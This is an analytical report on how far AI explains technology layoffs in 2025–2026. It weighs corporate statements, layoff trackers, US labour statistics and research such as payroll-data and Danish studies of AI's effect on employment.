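Gartner (2026) examined whether organizations that used AI and other automation successfully were more likely to cut jobs. In the third quarter of 2025, it surveyed 350 executives worldwide at organizations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. All were piloting or had deployed AI agents, intelligent automation or autonomous technologies. About 80% of the organizations had reduced their workforce. Reductions were nearly as common at organizations with modest or negative returns on the technology as at those with higher returns.

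This weakens the claim that AI had replaced the work. If it had, the companies where the technology worked best would probably have made more cuts. Cuts unrelated to AI, or based only on hopes for it, would produce the flat pattern Gartner found. Helen Poitevin, an analyst who worked on the study, told Angelo that the cuts looked like "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts".

But AI can do the work and still bring a poor return. If two companies each use AI to replace 100 people who cost $100,000 a year, each saves $10 million. If the first pays $4 million for its system and the second pays $12 million, the first gets an excellent return and the second loses money. Companies with high returns may also be growing, and may give employees more work when AI saves them time instead of dismissing them. That would hide a link between AI that works and job cuts, even if AI had caused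 many of the cuts at other companies.

The 80% figure is also hard to interpret because the survey had no comparison group. Every organization surveyed was using or testing the technology, so the result cannot show whether similar companies without it cut jobs less often. Gartner's announcement does not give the size of the reductions, and a company that cut 1% of its staff may count the same as one that cut 30%. The survey also predates the large technology layoffs of 2026 and today's much better AI agents.

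Gartner concludes that companies should invest in people who can guide and scale AI systems. It sells companies advice on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though this is no reason to doubt the survey's basic result.

### Rehiring after the cuts

If a company's software cannot do the work of the people it dismissed, the company should eventually need to replace them. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports Forrester's finding that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI. Forrester also expects employers to quietly refill half of those jobs, either abroad or at lower pay.

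Neither number measures rehiring. The 55% is the share of employers who express regret, and they may regret the damage to morale or how they handled the layoff without wanting the people back. The claim about half the layoffs is a forecast. Counts of people who returned are scarce and small. Business Today, for example, found about four at Block within a few weeks of the layoff.

The payments company Klarna shows how a well-publicized reversal can mislead. Clifford writes that it ended an AI-driven hiring freeze in May 2025 and began adding some customer-service staff so that customers could always speak to a person. But Rumage reports that Klarna had shed 40% of its workforce through the freeze and still expected to shrink by another third by 2030.

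To measure AI's part properly, researchers would need to follow the eliminated positions for a year or two and look for new openings, contractors and hiring abroad. Work sent abroad is especially easy to miss, because the company's domestic headcount stays low and layoff trackers don't subtract the new jobs. If Forrester's forecast is right, AI did not take over the work in those cases, but most of the people who lost their jobs will not get them back.

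A low rate of rehiring would not prove that AI had replaced anyone, because a company that had too many employees could also cut jobs and never refill them.

### Reasons to keep quiet about AI

Companies can also have good reasons to play down AI's part. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) reported in August that chief executives had become more careful about linking layoffs to AI. Etsy said AI had not driven its cuts. The membership platform Patreon said its 20% staff cut was not based on a belief that AI could replace people. Microsoft said AI was not replacing the 4,800 roles it had eliminated in July. All three added that AI was changing how they worked or what skills they needed.

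Those statements may be accurate, but the companies had an interest in making them. In a CBS News and YouGov poll in August, 61% of US adults thought AI would mean fewer economic opportunities for most people. Andy Challenger told Axios that a company can get "a really negative perception" if people think it is working hard to replace employees with software. That could put off customers and job applicants. An Etsy spokesperson said the company had chosen its wording intentionally.

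AI's share of announced job cuts in Challenger's monthly figures dropped sharply after July, which could mean that employers had become reluctant to name AI as a reason. But technology layoffs slowed at the same time, which may also explain the drop. The AI count jumped again in November, mostly because of other industries, so any reluctance to name AI apparently didn't extend to insurers and consumer goods companies.

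Companies can also say different things to different audiences. Rumage reports that Wired found none of 160 companies filing layoff notices in New York had ticked a box for automation, although some had credited AI with efficiency gains elsewhere. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted in 2025 that AI would shrink the company's office workforce, but the memo on its January layoffs did not explicitly mention AI, according to CBS News. Jassy had said that the company's cuts were "not really AI-driven, not right now at least". Either Amazon was playing down AI's part or the layoffs came before the effect he had predicted.

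The suspicion that companies hide AI's role predates the 2026 layoffs. Bradford (2025), in *Quick Hits in AI News*, thought the disruption was probably larger than it looked, and named IBM and Klarna among the few businesses that openly linked job cuts to AI. According to People Matters, a survey of laid-off workers by the careers site Resume Genius found that 22% said their employer had confirmed AI played a part, 31% suspected it had but had not heard so from their employer, and 47% did not think AI had contributed.

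The 31% may be wrong, since employees who know how little AI their team uses may not know next year's budget. Still, if a third of them are right, about one in ten people in the survey lost a job partly because of AI without the employer saying so. A count based on public statements would miss many of those cases. Nobody knows whether these omissions are larger or smaller than the overstatement from AI washing, so nobody can reliably correct the trackers' AI totals for both.

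### Cuts made in expectation of AI

Much of the disagreement over AI washing is about companies that cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later. Cappelli said of such companies, "They're just hoping." A *Harvard Business Review* survey of over 1,000 executives in December 2025 suggests that these cuts are common. According to Tom's Hardware, more than 600 of the executives had made layoffs because of what they expected AI to be able to do, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use.

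The contrast is less extreme than it looks, because the 600 include executives who made cuts of any size, while the 2% includes only those who made large cuts. Small cuts based on working AI may have been more common. Still, the survey is good evidence that expectations about AI led to more layoffs in late 2025 than working AI did.

Layoffs made because managers expect AI to take over the work are still partly due to AI. If managers would have kept 500 people without that expectation, then AI caused those layoffs, even if the software later falls short. Cappelli's objection is strong against the claim that AI already does the work, but it does not show that the company would have made the same cuts without AI.

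That is hard to establish, because a manager who needs to save money has a strong reason to be optimistic about software that might cut costs. Hiring data help somewhat. According to Fortune, Goldman's analysts found that companies discussing AI in connection with their workforce had reduced their job openings more sharply than others, so their talk about AI accompanied a real change in hiring plans. But a company short of money would also post fewer openings. Separating the two causes would require comparing companies in similar financial condition that expected different things from AI.

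## How the count compares with labour statistics

Government labor statistics do not use companies' explanations for layoffs, so AI washing cannot distort them, but they also cannot show how many jobs AI eliminated. They do indicate whether overall layoffs are rising, whether technology employment is shrinking, and how the count of 225,122 compares with all US layoffs.

### What the official figures measure

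| Statistic | What it measures | How the government gets it | What it records about the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| JOLTS | Openings, hires and departures each month | A sample of about 21,000 workplaces | Whether people quit, lost the job or left for another reason, such as retirement |
| Payroll employment | The number of jobs in each industry | A much larger monthly survey of employers | Nothing |
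| Unemployment claims | Applications for unemployment benefits | Weekly counts from state benefit offices | Whether people quit, lost the job for lack of work or lost it for misconduct |
| WARN notices | Planned mass layoffs and site closures | Notices that employers send to state governments | Usually nothing |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) runs both employer surveys. In its release for July, *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), layoffs and discharges include firings and the end of seasonal jobs. They leave out contractors and agency staff at the company where they work, because the BLS counts them at the firm that employs them.

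The BLS adjusts JOLTS every month so that hires minus departures stays close to the change in employment in the payroll survey. Because the two surveys are not independent, if both show technology employment shrinking, that is closer to one piece of evidence than two.

The payroll survey counts everyone paid for the period that includes the 12th of the month, so an employee who stops working in May but stays on the payroll through a 60-day notice period still counts as employed in June. The BLS also sorts jobs by what each workplace mainly does, so a job at an Amazon fulfillment center falls under transportation and warehousing, as Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) points out. None of these categories matches what the trackers call "technology companies".

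First estimates of payroll employment can also change a lot. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that revisions had removed 78,000 jobs from the September and October figures. September's gain shrank from 60,000 to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). The unemployment rate, 4.0% in November, comes from a separate survey of households.

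Unemployment claims are the quickest of these statistics, but they can miss technology layoffs or show them late. In some states people cannot collect benefits while they receive severance pay, and people who find new work quickly may never apply. The benefit office asks why the job ended because people who quit or were fired for misconduct often don't qualify, but it doesn't need to know why the employer eliminated the position.

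Under the WARN Act, an employer has to give a reason only if its notice is shorter than the law requires, and that reason only has to explain why the notice was short.

Adding a question about AI to JOLTS might not help much, because the person who fills in the form often works in payroll or human resources and knows how many people left, but not necessarily why executives cut the jobs.

### The count as a share of all layoffs

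There were about 12.1 million layoffs and discharges in the US from January through July 2026, according to USAFacts. That was 1.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025, a drop of about 170,000. There were another 1.6 million in September, as reported in Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026). Assuming 1.7 million for August, the total for the first nine months is about 15.4 million, so:

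tracker's count ÷ US layoffs and discharges = 225,122 ÷ 15.4 million = 1.5%

At that rate, US employers lay off or dismiss 225,122 people about every four days.

This comparison gives only an order of magnitude. The tracker covers the whole world and counts announcements, while JOLTS covers the US and counts people who have left. JOLTS also includes firings and the end of seasonal jobs, which technology trackers don't count. If about 70% of the tracker's layoffs were in the US, as in RationalFX's tally for 2025, their share of the JOLTS count would be about 1%.

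Technology layoffs are too small a share of the national total for JOLTS to confirm or refute the tracker's count. The count of 225,122 averages about 25,000 a month, and the BLS raised its estimate of layoffs for June by 19,000 when late reports came in. Technology layoffs could double without visibly changing the national figure. Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that the national layoff rate in October was 1%, near its historic low. That is good evidence against a general wave of layoffs, but it is little evidence about layoffs in technology.

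It is better to compare the cuts with the number of people who work at technology companies. CompTIA, a company that sells IT training and certifications, put that number at 5.3 million in the US in December 2025. If 70% of the 225,122 cuts were in the US, the US cuts would equal about 3% of those jobs.

Across the whole economy, a layoff rate of 1% a month adds up to about 9% over nine months, roughly three times the 3% counted for technology workers. The real difference is probably smaller, because the 3% leaves out firings and the many small layoffs that trackers miss.

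JOLTS has no technology category, but its information category includes software publishers, search engines and data processing, along with film, broadcasting and telecommunications. USAFacts found that the layoff rate in information was above its three-year average in July, while the national rate was slightly below its average for the previous 12 months. This is consistent with the trackers' evidence of a bad year for technology in a fairly calm labor market.

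### Fewer announced cuts overall, more in technology

In Challenger's count of announced cuts, technology cuts also rose while the total for all US industries fell. In its July report, the total from January through July was 477,033, down 41% from 806,383 a year earlier. The total through November was also down 41%, while technology cuts over those 11 months rose from 153,536 to 178,450.

Announced job cuts fell by 478,311 in 2026, and well over half of that drop came from the federal government. The Trump administration cut the federal workforce heavily in 2025, which made Challenger's total for that year unusually high. Blumenfeld reports that government cuts through November were down 92%, to 23,794, which implies a 2025 figure of roughly 300,000. Retail and warehousing, each down 77%, account for about another 30% of the overall drop.

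Excluding government, announced cuts fell by about 23% instead of 41%. Excluding technology as well, they fell by about 32%. The decline outside technology was therefore real, but smaller than the headline figure suggests. Announced cuts did not fall compared with 2023, a year without large federal cuts. Employers had announced 686,860 by the end of November 2023, against 692,510 in 2026.

The federal cuts also affect technology's share of all job cuts, which doubled from 13% to 26%. Most of that rise came from other employers announcing far fewer cuts. If technology companies had announced only as many cuts as in 2025, their share would still have risen to 23%.

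Announced cuts fell by 41% through July, while actual layoffs and discharges fell by only 1.4%. One reason for the difference is that the 477,033 cuts announced by July equal only about 4% of the layoffs and discharges in those months. Most of the rest were firings, the ends of seasonal jobs, and small layoffs that never made the news. Another reason is that many federal employees left in 2025 by accepting offers to resign, which JOLTS would count as quits.

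James and Pendell, in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, an article for Gallup, found that federal workers were still much more likely than others to report job cuts at their workplace. In the first quarter of 2026, nearly 38% said their employer was letting people go, compared with 17% of workers at for-profit companies. Challenger's count of government job cuts for 2026 may be low partly because agencies were still carrying out cuts announced the year before.

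### Layoffs and the change in employment

The change in employment depends on hiring and other departures as well as layoffs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, employers in the information sector hired 73,000 people in June 2026 while 85,000 left for any reason, so employment fell by about 12,000. In July they hired 68,000 and lost 70,000.

Technology layoffs in the US far exceeded the net fall in technology employment in 2025. CompTIA's *Key employment metrics, market insights and the impact of AI revealed* (2026) estimates that net technology employment in the US fell by about 33,600 that year, or 0.3%, counting both people who work at technology companies and technology staff in other industries. TrueUp counted 245,953 people laid off worldwide in 2025, of whom perhaps 170,000 were in the US. The net decline was about a fifth of the US figure, so hiring must have offset most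 of the layoffs, though the people hired were not necessarily those who had been laid off.

The information industry has shrunk more clearly. Wolf Street reports that the industry had 2.74 million jobs in November 2026, 109,000 (almost 4%) fewer than a year earlier. It lost only 7,000 of those jobs in the last three months, after losing an average of about 11,000 a month in the nine months before.

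Human Resources Director's *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it* (2026) reports that the information sector lost 23,000 jobs in August, almost three times its average monthly loss over the previous year. Challenger recorded few new technology cuts that month. The timing fits the trackers' data if people left the payroll some months after their layoffs were announced, and some of the August losses probably came from the large layoffs of the spring. But one month's figure is noisy, and the August losses may be unrelated to those layoffs.

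AI did not necessarily cause the decline. Wolf Street attributes it first to the correction of pandemic over-hiring and then to AI, but offers no evidence to separate their effects. It also notes that many information workers have moved to similar work at sites that the BLS classifies under another industry, which lowers employment in the information industry without eliminating any jobs. The industry's employment also fell for about a decade after the dot-com crash of 2000, without AI.

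### Jobs and openings for technology workers

CompTIA publishes two monthly estimates based on BLS data. One covers everyone who works at technology companies, and the other covers people in technology occupations in every industry.

| Month in 2026 | Change in technology industry jobs | Change in technology occupations | Unemployment rate in technology occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | +6,700 | +69,000 | 3.1% |
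| July | +3,700 | −26,000 | 2.8% |
| October | +7,200 | +26,000 | not given |

The May figures come from Georgia CEO's *Tech Hiring Lifts National Job Growth, Demonstrates Rising Demand for Tech Talent* (2026). The July figures come from CompTIA's *Technology sector adds jobs as employer demand for tech talent remains strong* (2026) and a report on it by the Chinese trade site CBINEWS, *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (2026). Targeted News Service carried the October figures.

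In August, technology companies reduced staff while employers across the economy added technical workers, according to CompTIA's *Technology occupations grow across US economy despite staffing pullback at tech companies* (2026). CompTIA's November release, *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026), also places the growth outside the technology industry. Programmers leaving software companies for hospitals or carmakers would produce this pattern, and a layoff tracker would record only their departures.

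The gains at technology companies are compatible with the losses in the information industry because the two categories overlap only in part. According to CBINEWS, July's hiring was mainly in cloud infrastructure, data processing, information services and semiconductor manufacturing. The payroll survey counts semiconductor jobs under manufacturing. Layoffs at a film studio reduce employment in information but should not affect CompTIA's figure.

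The occupation figures are less reliable than the industry figures. They come from the household survey, because the payroll survey doesn't record occupations, and technology workers are only a small part of the household sample. An increase of 69,000 one month and a decrease of 26,000 two months later could easily be mostly noise. CompTIA's estimates of how many people work in technology occupations are even harder to use. They fell from more than 6.6 million in December 2025 to about 5.9 million in May 2026. A loss of about 700,000 in five months is not believable, so CompTIA or the BLS probably changed which occupations count as technology.

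The unemployment rate for technology workers is more informative. It was 2.8% in July, well below the national rate of 4.3% and down from 3.3% in December 2025. If most of the people laid off at Oracle, Meta and Block had stayed out of work, the rate should have risen. But it leaves out young people looking for their first technology job, such as computer science graduates, because the BLS assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. It also leaves out people who gave up looking or took work in another field and stayed there.

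Employers were also advertising more technology jobs. CompTIA counted nearly 380,000 active postings in December 2025, and CBINEWS gives about 603,000 for July 2026, an increase of 59%. Software developers had the most postings of any technology occupation, at 46,082. CompTIA reported that hiring activity in November was still well ahead of the previous year.

Advertisements are not hires, and employers can post the same job several times or leave up an advertisement for a job they have no urgent plan to fill. JOLTS is stricter and counts an opening only if the job exists, it could start within 30 days and the employer is actively trying to fill it. Its count of openings in the information sector fell from 157,000 in July 2025 to 96,000 in July 2026. Some of the difference from CompTIA's figures must come from technology jobs in other industries, but CompTIA also has a commercial reason to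 present demand for technology skills as strong.

Later JOLTS data are more encouraging for office work in general. The US had 7.7 million job openings in October, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). Irwin reports that openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, fields often thought to be vulnerable to AI. The openings in finance had not yet turned into jobs, and Wolf Street shows employment there down 103,000 over the year.

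These figures rule out a collapse in US technology employment in 2026, but they do not show whether employment would have grown faster without AI. Researchers can estimate that only by comparing workers or companies that AI affects to different degrees.

### Checking announcements in California

WARN notices can help to check a tracker locally, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many technology companies have their headquarters. California publishes the employer, site and number of workers for each notice, so a reader could add up a company's Bay Area notices and compare the total with the worldwide cut it announced. If a company announced 5,000 cuts and gave notice to 1,200 people in the Bay Area, the notices would confirm those 1,200, but the other 3,800 could be in other places, or the company might never have made all the cuts.

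Challenger's state totals show how many cuts such a check would miss. Blumenfeld reports 137,050 announced cuts in California through November, in all industries. Challenger counted 178,450 technology cuts nationwide, so at least 41,400 were outside California. The actual number is probably much higher, because the California total also includes cuts at studios, hospitals and shops.

California's total was 21% lower than a year earlier, even though technology cuts rose nationally. A fall in Bay Area notices would therefore not prove that technology layoffs had fallen, unless those notices came only from technology companies.

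### What laid-off workers told Gallup

The laid-off workers in Gallup's survey were still out of work in the first quarter of 2026, and 1% of them named AI or automation as a reason for their layoff. According to James and Pendell, 80% of these workers had lost their jobs within the past year and 91% within the past two years.

Only 6% of the unemployed adults Gallup surveyed said they were out of work because of a layoff. In government statistics, people who lost a job usually make up close to half of the unemployed, so Gallup probably used "unemployed" more broadly, perhaps including many people who were not looking for work. The laid-off group may therefore have been small, which would make the 1% figure imprecise. With 300 laid-off respondents, for example, 1% would be three people, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 3%.

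The 1% is no lower than employers' own statements would suggest, though it looks surprisingly low next to the headlines. Challenger counted 54,836 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025. US layoffs and discharges averaged about 1.75 million a month that year, or about 21 million in total, so the AI-attributed cuts were about 0.3% of them. Gallup's definition of a layoff is narrower than the BLS category, which would raise that share, but there was still no reason to expect a large percentage of laid-off Americans to name AI at the start of 2026.

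Workers may also not know why they lost their jobs. Many of Gallup's respondents mentioned restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role, and James and Pendell acknowledge that AI could have influenced those decisions. A company that cuts a recruiting team to help pay for data centers may tell the recruiters only that it is reorganizing. A support worker may never learn that managers expected software to take over the work six months later. Conversely, someone who has read a lot about AI may blame it for a layoff that had more to do with falling sales.

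The survey covers every industry, so it gives only a rough upper limit on the share of laid-off technology workers who named AI as the main reason. Technology workers made up 13% of the laid-off group and 6% of employed people. If the 1% of laid-off people who named AI had all come from technology, they would have been about 8% of the laid-off technology workers (1 ÷ 13). Rounding in the 1% and 13% figures could raise that to about 12%. Most laid-off technology workers in early 2026 therefore did not name AI as the main reason, though the large layoffs at Oracle, Meta and Block had barely begun to affect people by then.

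Gallup also found that technology workers who had used AI less than once a month were three times as likely to have been laid off as those who used it more often. Companies may have kept workers who used AI, or they may have cut jobs in which AI was less useful. Some of the gap could also arise because people laid off a year or two earlier were describing jobs they held when fewer technology workers used AI.

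## What studies find about AI's effect on employment

AI's effect on employment is the difference between the number of people who have jobs and the number who would have had them without AI. Nobody can observe the second number. For example, when Block cut about 4,000 jobs and credited AI, outsiders couldn't tell how many of those people it would have kept without its AI tools.

Researchers estimate the missing number with a comparison group of workers or companies that AI has affected less. The method is called difference-in-differences:

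estimated effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

If employment falls by 4% in affected occupations and rises by 3% in the others, the estimated effect is −7 percentage points. This is right only if employment in the two groups would have changed at the same rate without AI. If programmers would have fared worse than electricians anyway, the estimate wrongly includes that difference in AI's effect.

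### Two kinds of comparison

Most US studies compare occupations by AI exposure, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do or help with. The most widely used scores come from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had the language model GPT-4 rate tasks listed in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. Researchers typically rank occupations by score, divide them into five groups and follow employment in each. This method covers almost the whole workforce, but the scores measure what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it.

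Other studies compare companies or workers that have adopted AI with those that have not, which Gartner's survey could not do. These studies measure actual use of AI, but adopters differ from non-adopters in other ways. A fast-growing company may buy AI tools and also hire more people, which would make it seem that AI had increased employment. AI can also affect companies that do not use it, for example by helping a competitor take their customers.

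### Young workers in US payroll data

The best-known exposure study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a large US payroll company. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. The study measures changes from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

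They found no general loss of jobs. Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6%, and in the most exposed fifth of occupations it still grew by about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

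The 13% estimate that many people know comes from the first version of this study, in August 2025. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) raised it to 16% that November. Both figures are declines relative to less exposed workers, after adjusting for shocks that hit a whole firm, so neither means that 13% or 16% of the jobs disappeared. The 19% figure isn't adjusted for those shocks, so reading the three numbers as a series exaggerates how fast the gap has grown. By the current measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026.

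The new measure is simpler, but the old one compared workers within the same firm, which guards against the possibility that firms with many exposed young workers simply had bad years. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers say the firm-adjusted estimates still point in the same direction but now depend more on how they set up the analysis. The result is therefore less secure than it looked in 2025.

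The gap is also much larger than the fall in young people's employment. The number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in more exposed ones. When someone becomes an electrician instead of a programmer, the gap widens because there is one fewer worker in a more exposed occupation and one more in a less exposed one, but total employment stays the same.

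The pattern extends beyond software work. Leaving out computer occupations barely changed the regression estimate for young workers, and leaving out technology firms shrank it only slightly. This also counts against a 2022 change in US tax law as the explanation. The change made programmers more expensive by stopping companies from deducting software development costs immediately, but it should have had little effect on hiring for other jobs exposed to AI, such as customer service.

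After ChatGPT's release, pay rose somewhat faster for software developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, although the difference later shrank. Average pay for the younger group may have risen because companies mainly stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise the average even if young developers were not in demand.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, so higher borrowing costs could explain the slowdown in hiring. To test this and other explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, in firms they could track from 2018. They then controlled for other differences between the occupations.

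| What the comparison controls for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap, because occupations that are very sensitive to them, such as construction jobs, tend to have low AI exposure. The measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the damage that the 2022 rate increases did to office work. But the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is hard to explain with interest rates alone.

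Pandemic over-hiring explains an earlier decline. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It had lost that gain by November 2022, then fell by roughly another 17 points. A simple correction of over-hiring should have ended near the 2018–2019 level. However, Frank and colleagues argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) that the deterioration began too early for generative AI to be the cause. In the payroll data, the first 13 points of the fall did come before ChatGPT, and their cause may have continued to operate after November 2022.

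Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. Controlling for the share of workers with a degree halves the gap, and with all three controls the remaining 8 points are not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI, no occupation has more than 35% graduates, so the study partly compares graduate jobs with non-graduate jobs. The smaller estimate is better if young graduates struggled for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is especially good at what people learn from textbooks, controlling for education removes part of AI's real effect.

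In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, employment of young workers fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed. Problems limited to graduates would not produce that pattern, so this result favors AI as the explanation, although the data are not enough to settle the question.

Remote work may explain much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler studied online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that the link was much weaker after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as the payroll data allowed, and the link remained. The two teams used different data and defined "junior" differently, so it is unclear whose result applies more widely.

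The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points, and possibly zero, in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey may explain some of the difference. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration. The evidence for a gap is strongest in office industries, and applying the 19% to the whole country would be a mistake.

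### Exposure scores and actual use

A job could have a high exposure score even if hardly anyone doing it uses AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do. The index separates automation, where users hand over a task, from uses where Claude helps them do it.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell most in occupations where people mainly used Claude for automation. An increase of one standard deviation in automation use (a typical difference between occupations) was associated with about 10 points less employment growth. Using Claude to assist with work had no clear link to young workers' employment. In the states that used Claude most, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19%, more than in other states.

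Interest rates and over-hiring would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is some of the best evidence that AI plays a part. But the usage data cover only one company's products, and the release used for the main results dates from March 2025, more than two years after the start of the decline it is supposed to explain.

Edlich and Slok (2026) used the same index in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper for the investment firm Apollo that covers 321 occupations through 2025. They found no detectable effect on employment but slower growth in real wages where AI use was high. An analysis of whole occupations could easily miss a decline among the youngest workers, who make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. The wage result is harder to reconcile with the payroll study, which found that trends in base pay differed little by AI exposure.

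The strongest evidence against a simple AI explanation comes from a Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026). It surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, customer support and accounting. The study linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours through December 2024. It then compared chatbot users with similar non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

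The estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, even for people who used chatbots every day, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect. But in workplaces with active chatbot programs, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output.

In Denmark, employment of early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI also fell, much as in the US, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. If companies were hiring fewer beginners because chatbots did the work, the decline should have been larger at the workplaces that encouraged their use.

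AI could still have caused the decline. Companies without a chatbot program may have postponed hiring until they knew what AI could do, or may have lost business to competitors that used it. The comparison is also less clear because about 40% of workers whose employers did nothing to support chatbot use had still used them at work. Even so, anyone who attributes the fall in junior jobs up to 2024 to AI has to explain why companies with and without chatbot programs looked the same.

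### What executives say about their own firms

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports a survey of almost 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but more than 90% of the executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. In the US, 89% said this.

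This seems to conflict with the *Harvard Business Review* survey from the same winter, in which most executives had made layoffs in expectation of AI. But the two surveys asked different questions, and *Harvard Business Review* may have reached executives who are unusually interested in AI. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues is the better guide to the typical firm because it used panels designed to represent firms of all sizes and industries, and its US and UK panels recruit executives by telephone without paying them. It is less useful for judging companies like Oracle and Block, because a few very large cuts would barely change the share of executives who report no effect.

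The US executives' answers imply that AI had lowered employment by an average of 0.09% over three years. That would be about 120,000 of the roughly 135 million private-sector jobs in the US. Through the end of 2025, Challenger had counted 71,825 job cuts that employers attributed to AI, which is of the same order of magnitude. The comparison is rough because the researchers had to convert broad answers into numbers, for example by treating any decrease of less than 5% as 2.5%.

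The same executives expected AI to have a larger effect over the next three years, reducing employment at their firms by 0.7% on average and by 1.2% in the US. In the UK, the expected reduction grew from 0.8% in early 2025 to 1.4% by the winter. US employees, who answered the same questions in December, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

These forecasts cover only existing firms, so they leave out any jobs that AI helps to create at new ones. The executives have predicted their own firms' employment well a year ahead, but that is weak evidence that their three-year forecasts will be accurate when the technology is changing this fast.

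### Whether older data apply to newer systems

Much of this evidence is about chatbots that answered questions, while the AI agents of late 2026 can carry out long tasks with little help. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree. It suggests that 2026 may be the first year AI was used widely enough at work for an effect on new graduates to show.

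Unemployment in this group did not jump in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. The official rate leaves out graduates who want a job but are not actively looking. Including them added almost two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. There was some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations that allow remote work, which gives that explanation a little more support.

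A Census Bureau working paper from the same month, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates with the most AI-exposed majors. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

Both findings can be right. If a fifth of graduates had such majors and AI affected nobody else, employment among all graduates would fall by only 1 percentage point, too little for a household survey with few recent graduates to detect. Also, a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less but still counts as employed.

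The Budget Lab at Yale tracks how the mix of occupations changes. If AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations at greatest risk, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The lab's first report covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found a broadly stable labor market. Its update of October 14, 2026 still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

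This is consistent with the payroll study, which also found no general loss of jobs. The mix of occupations would stay the same if companies hired experienced programmers instead of beginners, or if AI reduced employment in many occupations by a similar amount.

| Study | Latest data | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | No measurable effect on earnings or hours in Denmark |
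| Edlich and Slok | 2025 | No detectable effect on employment, slower wage growth |
| Yotzov and colleagues | January 2026 | More than 90% of executives report no effect on employment |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | A 19% gap for exposed workers aged 22 to 25, none for experienced workers |
| Fairlie and Wu | August 2026 | No significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates |
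| Yale Budget Lab | October 2026 update | No link between AI use and employment |

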